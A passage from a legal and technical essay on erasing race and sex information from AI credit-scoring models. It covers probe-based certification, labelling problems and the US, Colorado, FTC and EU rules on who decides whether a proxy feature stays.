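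A lender could use the colour-blind principle to defend an edit by saying that it wanted the model to ignore race and accepted whatever approval rates resulted. That purpose differs from altering the racial balance, and the lender's conduct would show whether it was the real one. The defence would be hard to make if the lender had tried ten erasers and kept the one with the smallest racial gap in approvals. A firm whose model favoured Black candidates, as Karvonen and Marks's models did, could make it easily because the edit would work against those candidates.

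European law is more favourable to the lender. The AI Act permits firms to process sensitive data to correct bias, which would make little sense if the correction were itself unlawful. The Court of Justice has not confirmed this inference.

### Fair networks that infer sex

The claim that a corrected model treats everyone by one rule faces a technical objection. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks trained for demographic parity, which means giving favourable predictions to two groups at the same rate. Training commonly enforces this by penalising the network for any gap between the two rates. The network never receives anyone's sex or race when it makes a prediction, but the researchers suspected that it infers each person's group and compensates.

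They used photographs of celebrities labelled with features such as "smiling", "young", "attractive" and "male". For each of 72 pairings of a feature to predict and a feature to protect, they trained networks with twelve strengths of penalty. They then trained a linear probe to read the protected feature from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairings, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected feature easier to read, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When networks were trained to predict "attractive" equally often for men and women, the probe's accuracy at reading "male" rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

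Next they built a network that compensates openly. It has two outputs, an ordinary score *f* and an estimate *g* of the person's sex, and combines them:

*F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂*

If *g* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *a₁* is 5, a woman can pass with an ordinary score 5 points lower than a man needs. With suitable values of *a₁* and *a₂*, this formula reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network did when trained from a different random start. The researchers then replaced each person's estimated sex with a typical value for the other sex. In the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining with a new random start changed about 7%. Where the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

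Lohaus and colleagues build a legal argument on this. A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex, even as affirmative action. They argue that acting on an inferred characteristic can be disparate treatment, and that their two-output network does this by design. Since the penalised networks behave in the same way, they conclude that those networks probably break the law too. This last step is the weakest, because the researchers changed the estimate of sex only in their imitation of the penalised network, and two networks can make similar decisions for different reasons. They also worked with faces, which reveal sex far more clearly than a loan form reveals race. Lohaus and colleagues call for legal reform that would explicitly allow such methods.

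The study did not test erasure, which removes the characteristic from the network's representations. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their findings to hold for such methods, although they wonder whether earlier layers might still use the characteristic. If their expectation is right, erasure should be legally safer than a fairness penalty.

The algebra of linear erasure makes this less certain. In the two-activation example with uncorrelated activations, LEACE sets *h₁*, which is higher on average for Black applicants, to 4 for everyone. If the network's risk score is 2*h₁* + *h₂*, the edited score is

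*h₂ + 8 = (2h₁ + h₂) − 2 × (h₁ − 4)*

The left side leaves out *h₁*, while the right side adjusts the original score using an estimate of race from *h₁*. A Black applicant at (7, 9) goes from 23 to 17, and a White applicant at (3, 9) goes from 15 to 17. Both descriptions are correct. With two groups, any linear score after LEACE equals the original score minus a multiple of the best linear estimate of race's deviation from its average, which is the same form as the openly compensating network.

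Adjusting for inferred race can be the same calculation as dropping a field that reveals race, and no American court is likely to treat dropping the field as disparate treatment on that basis alone. A court would therefore have to look at the lender's purpose and at how much the edit removes, rather than at the form of the calculation. An edit that removes only the model's reliance on race is easier to defend than one that, like LEACE, also removes group differences in job history.

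### Estimated labels

Most consumer lenders have no record of applicants' race. Asking for it is risky in the United States, where the CFPB says that asking about marital status or age without a permitted purpose is direct evidence that the lender may have considered that information. Lenders therefore estimate race from names and addresses, though the agency has not assured them that they may.

Random labeling mistakes do little harm to a linear eraser. They shrink the measured difference between the groups' averages but don't change its direction, which is what the eraser removes. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. Suppose a lender has 100 Black and 100 White applicants. Half the Black applicants live in a mainly Black district, and all the other applicants live elsewhere. If the lender infers race from address, it labels 50 people as Black and 150 as White. The model has one activation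 for the district and another, *p*, for phrasing, which is 1 for every Black applicant and 0 for every White one.

After LEACE, *p* averages 0.5 in both labelled groups, and a linear probe trained on the same labels detects no difference between them. But *p* is now 0.17 for the White applicants and 1.17 for the 50 Black applicants from other districts, so anyone who knew their race could still use *p* to separate these two groups perfectly. The lender would have certified the erasure in good faith, but the certificate would be wrong about half of its Black applicants, and checking it again with the same estimates would not reveal the error.

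### Erasing without labels

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They used data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can write a short description of themselves, to predict whether readers would rate an answer as helpful. They wanted the prediction not to depend on who wrote the answer.

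Their method, H-SAL, turns each answer into a list of activations *x* and its writer's self-description into another list *h*. It then multiplies every entry of *x* by every entry of *h* and averages over all the examples:

*Ω = average of x hᵀ*

The result shows which directions in the answers vary together with what people write about themselves. H-SAL deletes the 50 strongest of these directions from *x* without using gender or country labels. The table compares it with SAL, an older method that uses those labels. The figures measure how much the rate of correct predictions differs between groups of users, in percentage points averaged over three language models.

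| Site and characteristic | No erasure | SAL, using labels | H-SAL, using self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics, country | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Stack Overflow, gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| English, level of activity on the site | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

H-SAL often did better than the method with labels, but it also deleted more directions in these tests and usually lowered accuracy more. On Stack Overflow, erasing country with labels lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 66.8%, and H-SAL lowered it to 65.1%. H-SAL made little difference to gender bias. The study did not cover race, and the gender labels used to check the results were guesses made by matching users' names against records of baby names in England and Wales.

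A lender could try the same thing with the sentences applicants write about themselves. It would not have to label anyone by race, which weakens the argument that it classified people. In Europe it would also have less sensitive data to protect, though the sentences might still reveal someone's origin or religion. But people describing themselves also mention their jobs and qualifications, so the method would delete some of what predicts repayment. Avoiding labels would not change the lender's purpose either, and if it chose the method to alter the racial balance, the Office of Legal Counsel would presumably object as much as it would to an eraser fitted using race labels. A lender that never measures race also cannot show that the edit worked, and Shao and colleagues needed labels for their own evaluation.

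### What a clean probe result certifies

Suppose an auditor reports that probes can no longer predict applicants' race from the activations of the lender's model. That result covers only one kind of probe, one layer, one set of applicants and one set of race labels. Even a perfect result would describe only the model's activations, and discrimination law applies to its decisions.

The edit also changes what a claimant can prove. Suppose the average scores of Black and White applicants differ by 10 points, of which 3 come through the model's estimate of race and 7 through gaps in job history. Before the edit, an investigator with access to the model could change the race estimate and show that some refusals became approvals. This would be about the best evidence of direct discrimination a model could provide. A narrow edit reduces the gap to 7 points and removes that evidence from the model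 in use. In Europe, the lender can try to justify the remaining gap. Under the federal credit rule, a borrower with a personal loan cannot challenge it as a discriminatory effect.

In this example the edit has removed 3 points of unjustified penalty. But if the lender then retrains the last layer on its old, biased records, that layer may give more weight to job history, postcode and school because they stand in for the missing estimate, and the gap might return to 9 points. The lender could still truthfully say that its model has no race feature that the probe can find. The disparity would be nearly as large as before, but an investigator who could previously have pointed to a single direction would now find it spread over many small weights, each with a plausible business explanation.

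Erasure can hide a breach without anyone acting dishonestly. A lender may sincerely take a clean test result as proof of compliance and stop looking. A court that accepted the result as proof would be making the same mistake, since the test doesn't cover the other ways race can affect a loan. The result is reasonable evidence only that the lender looked for one kind of reliance on race and, within the limits of the test, removed it.

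### Checking an edited model

Outcome tests are the most direct check. An auditor compares approval and error rates between groups before and after the edit, using several measures because they can move in opposite directions. This shows whether the disparity shrank but not why any remains. Stronger probes help explain the remaining disparity if the auditor includes nonlinear ones, applies them to several layers, and uses new applicants whose race the lender knows from a source other than the labels used for the edit. The auditor should also run the probes separately on people who repaid and people who defaulted.

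Causal interventions come closer to the legal question. The auditor can change "wife" to "husband" on the form, or shift any estimate of race that a stronger probe has found, and see whether decisions change. If they do, the erasure has failed, but if they don't, that doesn't prove it worked.

The lender should also keep the unedited model, because running both versions on the same applications is the only way to see exactly whose decisions the edit changed. If the lender retrained the model as well, some changes will be due to chance. Lohaus and colleagues saw about 7% of decisions change from retraining alone, so the auditor would need several retrained copies for comparison. Lenders may be reluctant to keep such a record because a Black applicant refused by the old model could use it to show that race mattered, and a White applicant refused by the new one could use it to bring a claim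 modelled on *Ricci*.

All these checks depend on access. Fagan proposes a competition in which claimant and firm each build a model and test it on "lock-box" data that neither has seen. The winner is the model that achieves the firm's legitimate goal with the least power to act as a proxy. Nobody has to examine the inside of the firm's model, so the method works for an opaque network and even for a committee. Fagan imagines a human resources committee that considers 300 managers for promotion and rejects all 25 who are over 40. If the claimants' model picks a more balanced group with the same projected profit, they have found a less discriminatory alternative without learning how the committee reasoned.

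Some scholars would make firms search for alternatives because firms can do it more cheaply. Fagan would leave the search to claimants, as long as they can get test data, because a firm has a strong incentive to stop searching early. Claimants would still need training data good enough to compete with a bank's. Fagan suggests public datasets and synthetic data, but synthetic data is only as realistic as the assumptions used to build it. Measuring how strongly a feature acts as a proxy for race also requires race labels again.

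Fagan also warns that a decision-maker could make its choices first and then construct an inoffensive process that yields the same ones. His example is a university, but a court shown a lending model that had undergone erasure would also need to know that this version refused the claimant. He proposes that the university commit in advance, either by announcing its algorithm before the admissions season or by keeping the same one for several years. A lender could not easily keep one eraser for years, because it has to refit the eraser when the form or the applicants change. But it could deposit each version with an outside party before using it, along with the source of the labels and the test results, so that a court could later run the model that made the decision.

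## Who draws the line in practice

Suppose the lender has built its scoring model on another company's open language model. Its engineers find an internal feature that activates when an application mentions certain districts. Most applicants from those districts are Black, and unemployment there is high, so the feature predicts both race and default. No statute or regulation mentions such features. Several people and organisations can influence whether the feature stays in the model, at different stages and with different views of the evidence.

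| Who | When | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Before anyone builds the model | Testimony and studies, rarely a particular model | Ban a practice, set a threshold or require tests |
| Standards bodies | Before sale, mainly in Europe | Their members' experience | Describe tests that count as compliance |
| Developer of the base model | During training | Every activation, but not the lender's applicants | Make an edit that affects every user |
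| Lender | While building and using the model | Its own data and, if the base model is open, the activations | Keep, adjust or remove the feature |
| Agencies | In advance through rules, later through inspections | A supervised lender's documents and tests | Demand changes or impose penalties |
| Outside auditors | When somebody hires them | Whatever the contract allows | Report and recommend |
| Applicants | After a refusal | The decision and some reasons for it | Complain, ask for a review or sue |
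| Courts | After somebody sues | What the two sides produce | Award damages or forbid a practice |

The bodies that can make a general rule will probably never see the district feature, and the lender, which can see it, has a financial interest in whether the model may use it.

### How lenders decide now

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American financial institutions test their models for discrimination. They did not interview small lenders or state regulators, and they finished collecting data before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its credit rule.

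Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. Its reviewers ask whether each input is a protected characteristic or an obvious stand-in for one, and whether it has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They may also measure how strongly it correlates with race or sex. A former regulator said that lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones may not go into a model. A green variable can still correlate with race, as Fagan points out about income, credit scores and debt.

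These lists cover a model's input data. If the lender put postcode on its red list, the model could still learn the district feature, because applicants mention where they live when they explain what the loan is for.

Regulators have not told lenders how much correlation is too much, and several people wanted the CFPB to give them a number. One lawyer complained that there was still "no concrete, crispy, guidance", and an engineer said that any reasonable method of testing would do. Another engineer had perhaps never seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. Lenders do respond to clear signals. When the CFPB indicated that lenders could estimate race from surnames and addresses, many took this as tacit permission to run tests that need racial data.

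Lenders also choose how much accuracy they will give up to reduce a disparity. Suppose removing the district feature lowers the model's AUC from 0.760 to 0.755, a loss of about 0.7%, and narrows the gap in approval rates between White and Black applicants from 12 percentage points to 8. Some interviewees described building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. A lender with that policy would remove the feature. The former regulator had seen several companies that accepted no loss. Those companies would keep the feature, and either kind of lender could write a memo defending its choice.

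A vendor thought the strictest lenders were inconsistent. These lenders would let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, but wouldn't accept a smaller loss to make the model fairer.

The fair lending team usually cannot enforce its view. One engineer said company policy allowed an executive to decide that a less discriminatory model was not worth the cost and to accept the legal risk of using the original. Black and colleagues heard similar accounts from others.

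Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. The builders cannot see data on race, and at some lenders they cannot see the test results either, so they may hear only that they must change the model. One lender gave its builders an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could run it, fearing that 150 runs would amount to giving them the demographic data. Lawyers set up these barriers to avoid disparate treatment. Many lenders would probably reject concept erasure for the same reason, since it usually needs race labels, although Black and colleagues think the legal fear is mistaken. One engineer's firm adopted a modern debiasing method and found it far more effective than removing inputs one at a time.

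### Inspectors and what they stopped asking

Lenders reviewed their models mainly because of inspections. Financial regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment law, almost always waits for one. A lawyer whose bank went through fair lending examinations "all the time" worried more about them than about lawsuits, and said the bank would not review its models without the legal risk.

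The same pressure limited what lenders looked for. One engineer said they tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Another said many institutions wanted to look as if they were searching for alternatives, which takes less work than a thorough search. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify the result.

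An agency can also withdraw this pressure quickly, without new legislation. Before the CFPB changed its credit rule, it said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues think this effectively ended its reviews for disparate impact. Under the new rule, a federal examiner who saw the district feature in a personal loan model would have little reason to object unless someone had intended it to disadvantage Black applicants.

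### The question that the tests leave open

An agency that wanted to give lenders a number would find several candidates in the technical literature, but none of them settles whether a proxy is justified. Datta and colleagues are the most explicit about this. Their definition of proxy discrimination has two parts:

*Program p discriminates by proxy if it contains a proxy use w for which O(w) = false*

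Software can find *w*. *O* is the "normative judgment oracle". In computer science, an oracle is a component that answers a question without anyone having to specify how it does so. Here it returns "true" if the use is appropriate and "false" if it isn't, and human experts have to supply the answer. The researchers assume that an oracle is available, and their software repairs whatever the oracle rejects.

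Under the definition, the same model does not discriminate if the lender's lawyer acts as the oracle and accepts the district feature as a measure of unemployment, but does discriminate if a civil rights agency acts as the oracle and rejects the feature. The definition does not require the lawyer and the agency to agree, or specify what they must know about the feature before they answer.

The right answer can also change. Datta and colleagues mention hairstyles, which American law did not treat as proxies for race, even when the two were strongly correlated, because people choose their hairstyles. Since 2019, California and many other states have banned discrimination over hairstyles associated with race. An oracle's judgment of a hiring model that was right in 2017 could therefore now be wrong in some states.

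Datta and colleagues make it obvious that somebody has to decide which features to forbid, whereas a numerical threshold can hide that choice. Sharma's test lets the firm set the threshold, and Sharma suggests using features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This would make the firm more consistent, but it assumes that credit scores are acceptable. Swisher would have lawmakers set the threshold, and concedes that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

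When people remove features by hand, as in SHIFT, a reviewer decides what to delete by reading a description of each feature. A feature that responds to a city district might be described as "addresses in the east of the city" or "areas with high unemployment". Both could accurately summarize the passages that activate it, but a reviewer would be much more likely to delete the feature if given the first description. Whoever writes the descriptions, whether an engineer or another language model, therefore also influences which features are removed.

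### When the developer makes the edit

The company that developed the base model could remove the district feature before any lender used it. This would save each lender the work, and applicants would not depend on their lender's diligence. But the developer would also be deciding for every other user. A children's clinic might use the same model to pick out patients who should have a blood test for lead, and the district is useful if its old housing contains lead paint. Sex is a clearer case. A lender may have to ignore it, but a hospital needs it to interpret a haemoglobin test, because normal levels are higher in men than in women.

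A developer cannot foresee all these uses. In their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), the Justice Department and other federal agencies warned that developers do not always understand or account for the contexts in which others will use their systems.

There is also evidence that a single edit may not work in every setting. Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models* describes a study in which Julian Nyarko and co-authors looked for neurons that were active only when a prompt involved a racial minority. Switching these neurons off reduced bias without much harm to the model's general usefulness, but a set of neurons that worked for financial decisions did not necessarily work for commercial transactions or hiring. The researchers conclude that the law should focus on the companies that deploy models, because no developer can offer one solution for every use.

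That is a good reason not to let a developer certify its model as free of bias for all purposes, but a weaker reason to excuse developers from responsibility. A lender that rents a closed model and receives only its answers can test those answers but cannot find or remove an internal feature. If the lender were solely responsible, it would have a duty it lacks the tools to carry out. The developer could instead be required to provide access to the activations, or to make an edit at the lender's request that applies only to that lender.

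According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require developers to tell deployers about a system's intended and inappropriate uses, its limitations, and the kinds of data used to train it. If the system discriminates, the law divides fault between the developer and the deployer based on how responsible each was. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

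A developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in an unintended way. The developer of a general language model could therefore protect itself by stating that the model is not meant for credit decisions. A lender that used it anyway would probably be solely responsible for the district feature, even though the developer's training data helped create it.

The new law replaced a stricter 2024 law that never took effect. The earlier law would have required developers to document foreseeable risks of discrimination. Deployers would have had to assess their systems before using them and take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The new law mostly relies on disclosure and applies the state's existing discrimination laws. Lenders in Colorado will have to tell applicants more about their models, but the AI law does not require them to search for features like this one.

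### The federal challenge to state laws

Even the weaker Colorado law may conflict with federal policy. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). In response, the FTC released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026.

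The FTC bases its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. It assumes that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal therefore deceives them, even if it does so to obey a state law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the agency's main worry about Colorado is that a company might suppress a correct result to avoid a disparate outcome for a protected group. Since a state cannot make a company break federal law, the FTC concludes that federal law prevails wherever the two conflict.

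PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* points out that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the agency has to show an implied conflict. Courts usually find one when a company cannot obey both laws at once. But the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do. A lender could remove the district feature, disclose the removal, and comply with both laws. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, which courts also accept as a conflict, but that is harder to argue for a statute against deception.

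The theory also fits loans poorly. The lender, not the applicant, uses the model and relies on its answers, and the lender knows about the edit because it ordered it. A default-risk score is an estimate, so it can be more or less accurate on average, but it is not true or false of one person the way a statement of fact is.

Federal law itself requires some lenders to accept less accurate scores. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, for example, adding race and sex would have corrected the model's errors. If every legal limit on accuracy counted as suppressing the truth, the federal ban on using race would too. The FTC could reply that Congress may limit accuracy and a state may not, but then it would be objecting to who made the rule.

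EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and two other organisations told the FTC that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency had no power to displace state AI laws that Congress had left in place. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said it was false that a company could break Section 5 by complying with state AI laws. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Experiments support NCLC in some cases, such as when a model has learned from biased ratings, but erasing information about race often does reduce accuracy when race is associated with the outcome.

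Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. A policy statement would show how the agency intended to use its powers, but a court would decide whether a state law remained valid.

The courts have not yet answered that question. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's original law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, 2026. The case led to a pause in enforcement, but only because the legislature was likely to replace the law. The FTC says the replacement raises many of the same concerns.

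Other states have made different choices. Arnold & Porter report that Texas requires both intent and an adverse outcome for a discrimination claim under its AI law. Under Connecticut's new law, employers cannot defend themselves by pointing to their use of automated tools, but courts can give them credit for testing those tools for bias. For a national firm using one hiring model, evidence of those tests could matter a great deal in Connecticut and little in Texas.

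### European standards written by private bodies

The EU's AI Act leaves important details about bias to technical standards. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. Many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

The standards are voluntary, but firms have a strong reason to use them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that any system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. For credit scoring, the provider normally checks compliance itself, without outside approval. The provider of the lender's model could therefore choose the standard's tests, run them, judge the results and declare that the model complies.

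Engineers are well placed to write some parts of a bias standard, such as how to measure error rates or how many people a test needs. But they have no special authority to decide how large a difference between Black and White applicants is acceptable. A committee could avoid that question by requiring each provider to choose and document its own limit, but this would return the decision to the providers.

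The presumption also covers only the AI Act. A borrower could still claim indirect discrimination over a model that followed every relevant standard, and a court would have to decide for itself whether using the district feature was proportionate.

Public access to the standards has also been a problem, because standards bodies earn money by selling them. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The case concerned toy safety, but the same reasoning would help an applicant who wanted to know what a bias standard required.

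### What applicants, auditors and courts can find out

A refused applicant in the United States is entitled to the main reasons. The lender's letter might mention short employment or high debt. It would probably not mention the district feature, which has no name outside the engineering team and may have affected the score only together with other features.

Colorado's new law will also let people correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review an adverse decision. Correction won't help an applicant whose address is accurate, even if the model uses it to estimate race. A human reviewer could discount the feature's effect only if they knew about it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this law, and in many cases the company will have 60 days to fix a violation first.

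An outside auditor can learn much more if the lender allows it. But a lender that chooses and pays its auditor can limit what the auditor asks, and it may not want a written record of the answers. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk.

Courts can compel disclosure, with exceptions. In May 2026 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* refused to give the plaintiff the company's bias-testing data. Swisher explains that the judge accepted Workday's account that its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice, though the underlying data might still be available. Law firms have since recommended that clients put lawyers in charge of bias tests. A lender that found the district feature in such a test might be able to withhold that finding from a borrower who later sued.

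Swisher proposes that government agencies assess high-stakes models before anyone uses them. A firm would disclose its training data, features and test results, and the agency or an independent auditor would measure how much the model reveals about race. People affected by the model could then comment. Residents might point out, for example, that a feature in a lending model tracks districts where banks used to refuse loans. Someone other than the lender would therefore review the feature while there was still time to change it. The proposal also requires agencies that are willing to do the work. Swisher would put the EEOC in charge of job models and the housing department in charge of housing models, but both are under an administration that opposes liability for discriminatory effects.

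### Who should decide

Elected legislators have the strongest claim to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce a racial disparity, because the decision affects who is made worse off and voters can remove the people who make it. But legislatures are slow, and they could not sensibly vote on individual internal features. Prince and Schwarcz have suggested allowing insurers and similar firms to use only variables approved in advance. That could work for fields on a form, but an internal feature may disappear or change its meaning when the lender retrains its model, so a list of approved features would soon be out of date.

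Agencies can hire specialists, inspect many lenders and apply the same test to all of them, but their positions can change between administrations. In 2024 the FTC joined other agencies in warning about discriminatory automated systems. Two years later it warned that efforts to avoid disparate outcomes might deceive consumers. A lender that removed the district feature to satisfy one administration might have to defend the removal to the next. Writing the main test into a statute would make such reversals harder.

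Judges must hear both sides and explain their decisions, and they are less exposed to elections than agencies. But they see only the disputes somebody brings, often years after the lender has replaced the model. Few judges could tell a good probe from a bad one without help. They are better suited to reviewing a lender's reasons than to choosing a threshold for a whole industry.

The developer knows the most about the base model and could treat all its customers alike. But it has no relationship with the people who apply for loans, and neither they nor their representatives can vote it out or, in most cases, sue it successfully. The lender has better evidence about this use, since it knows what the feature adds to its predictions and whom it affects, but it is also the party that profits from keeping the feature.

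The best arrangement would probably let the lender investigate the feature but not choose the standard for judging it. A statute could set the burden of justification, and an agency could turn that into a number, such as the loss of accuracy a lender must accept for a given reduction in disparity. The lender would have to record why it kept the feature and show that record to an examiner. The developer would have to give the lender enough access to the model to investigate the feature. Some lenders would still manipulate their tests, but they could no longer pick the threshold after seeing the results.

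For now, the lender makes most of these choices itself, and its decision about the district feature may depend on whether an executive thinks 0.005 of AUC is worth the risk.
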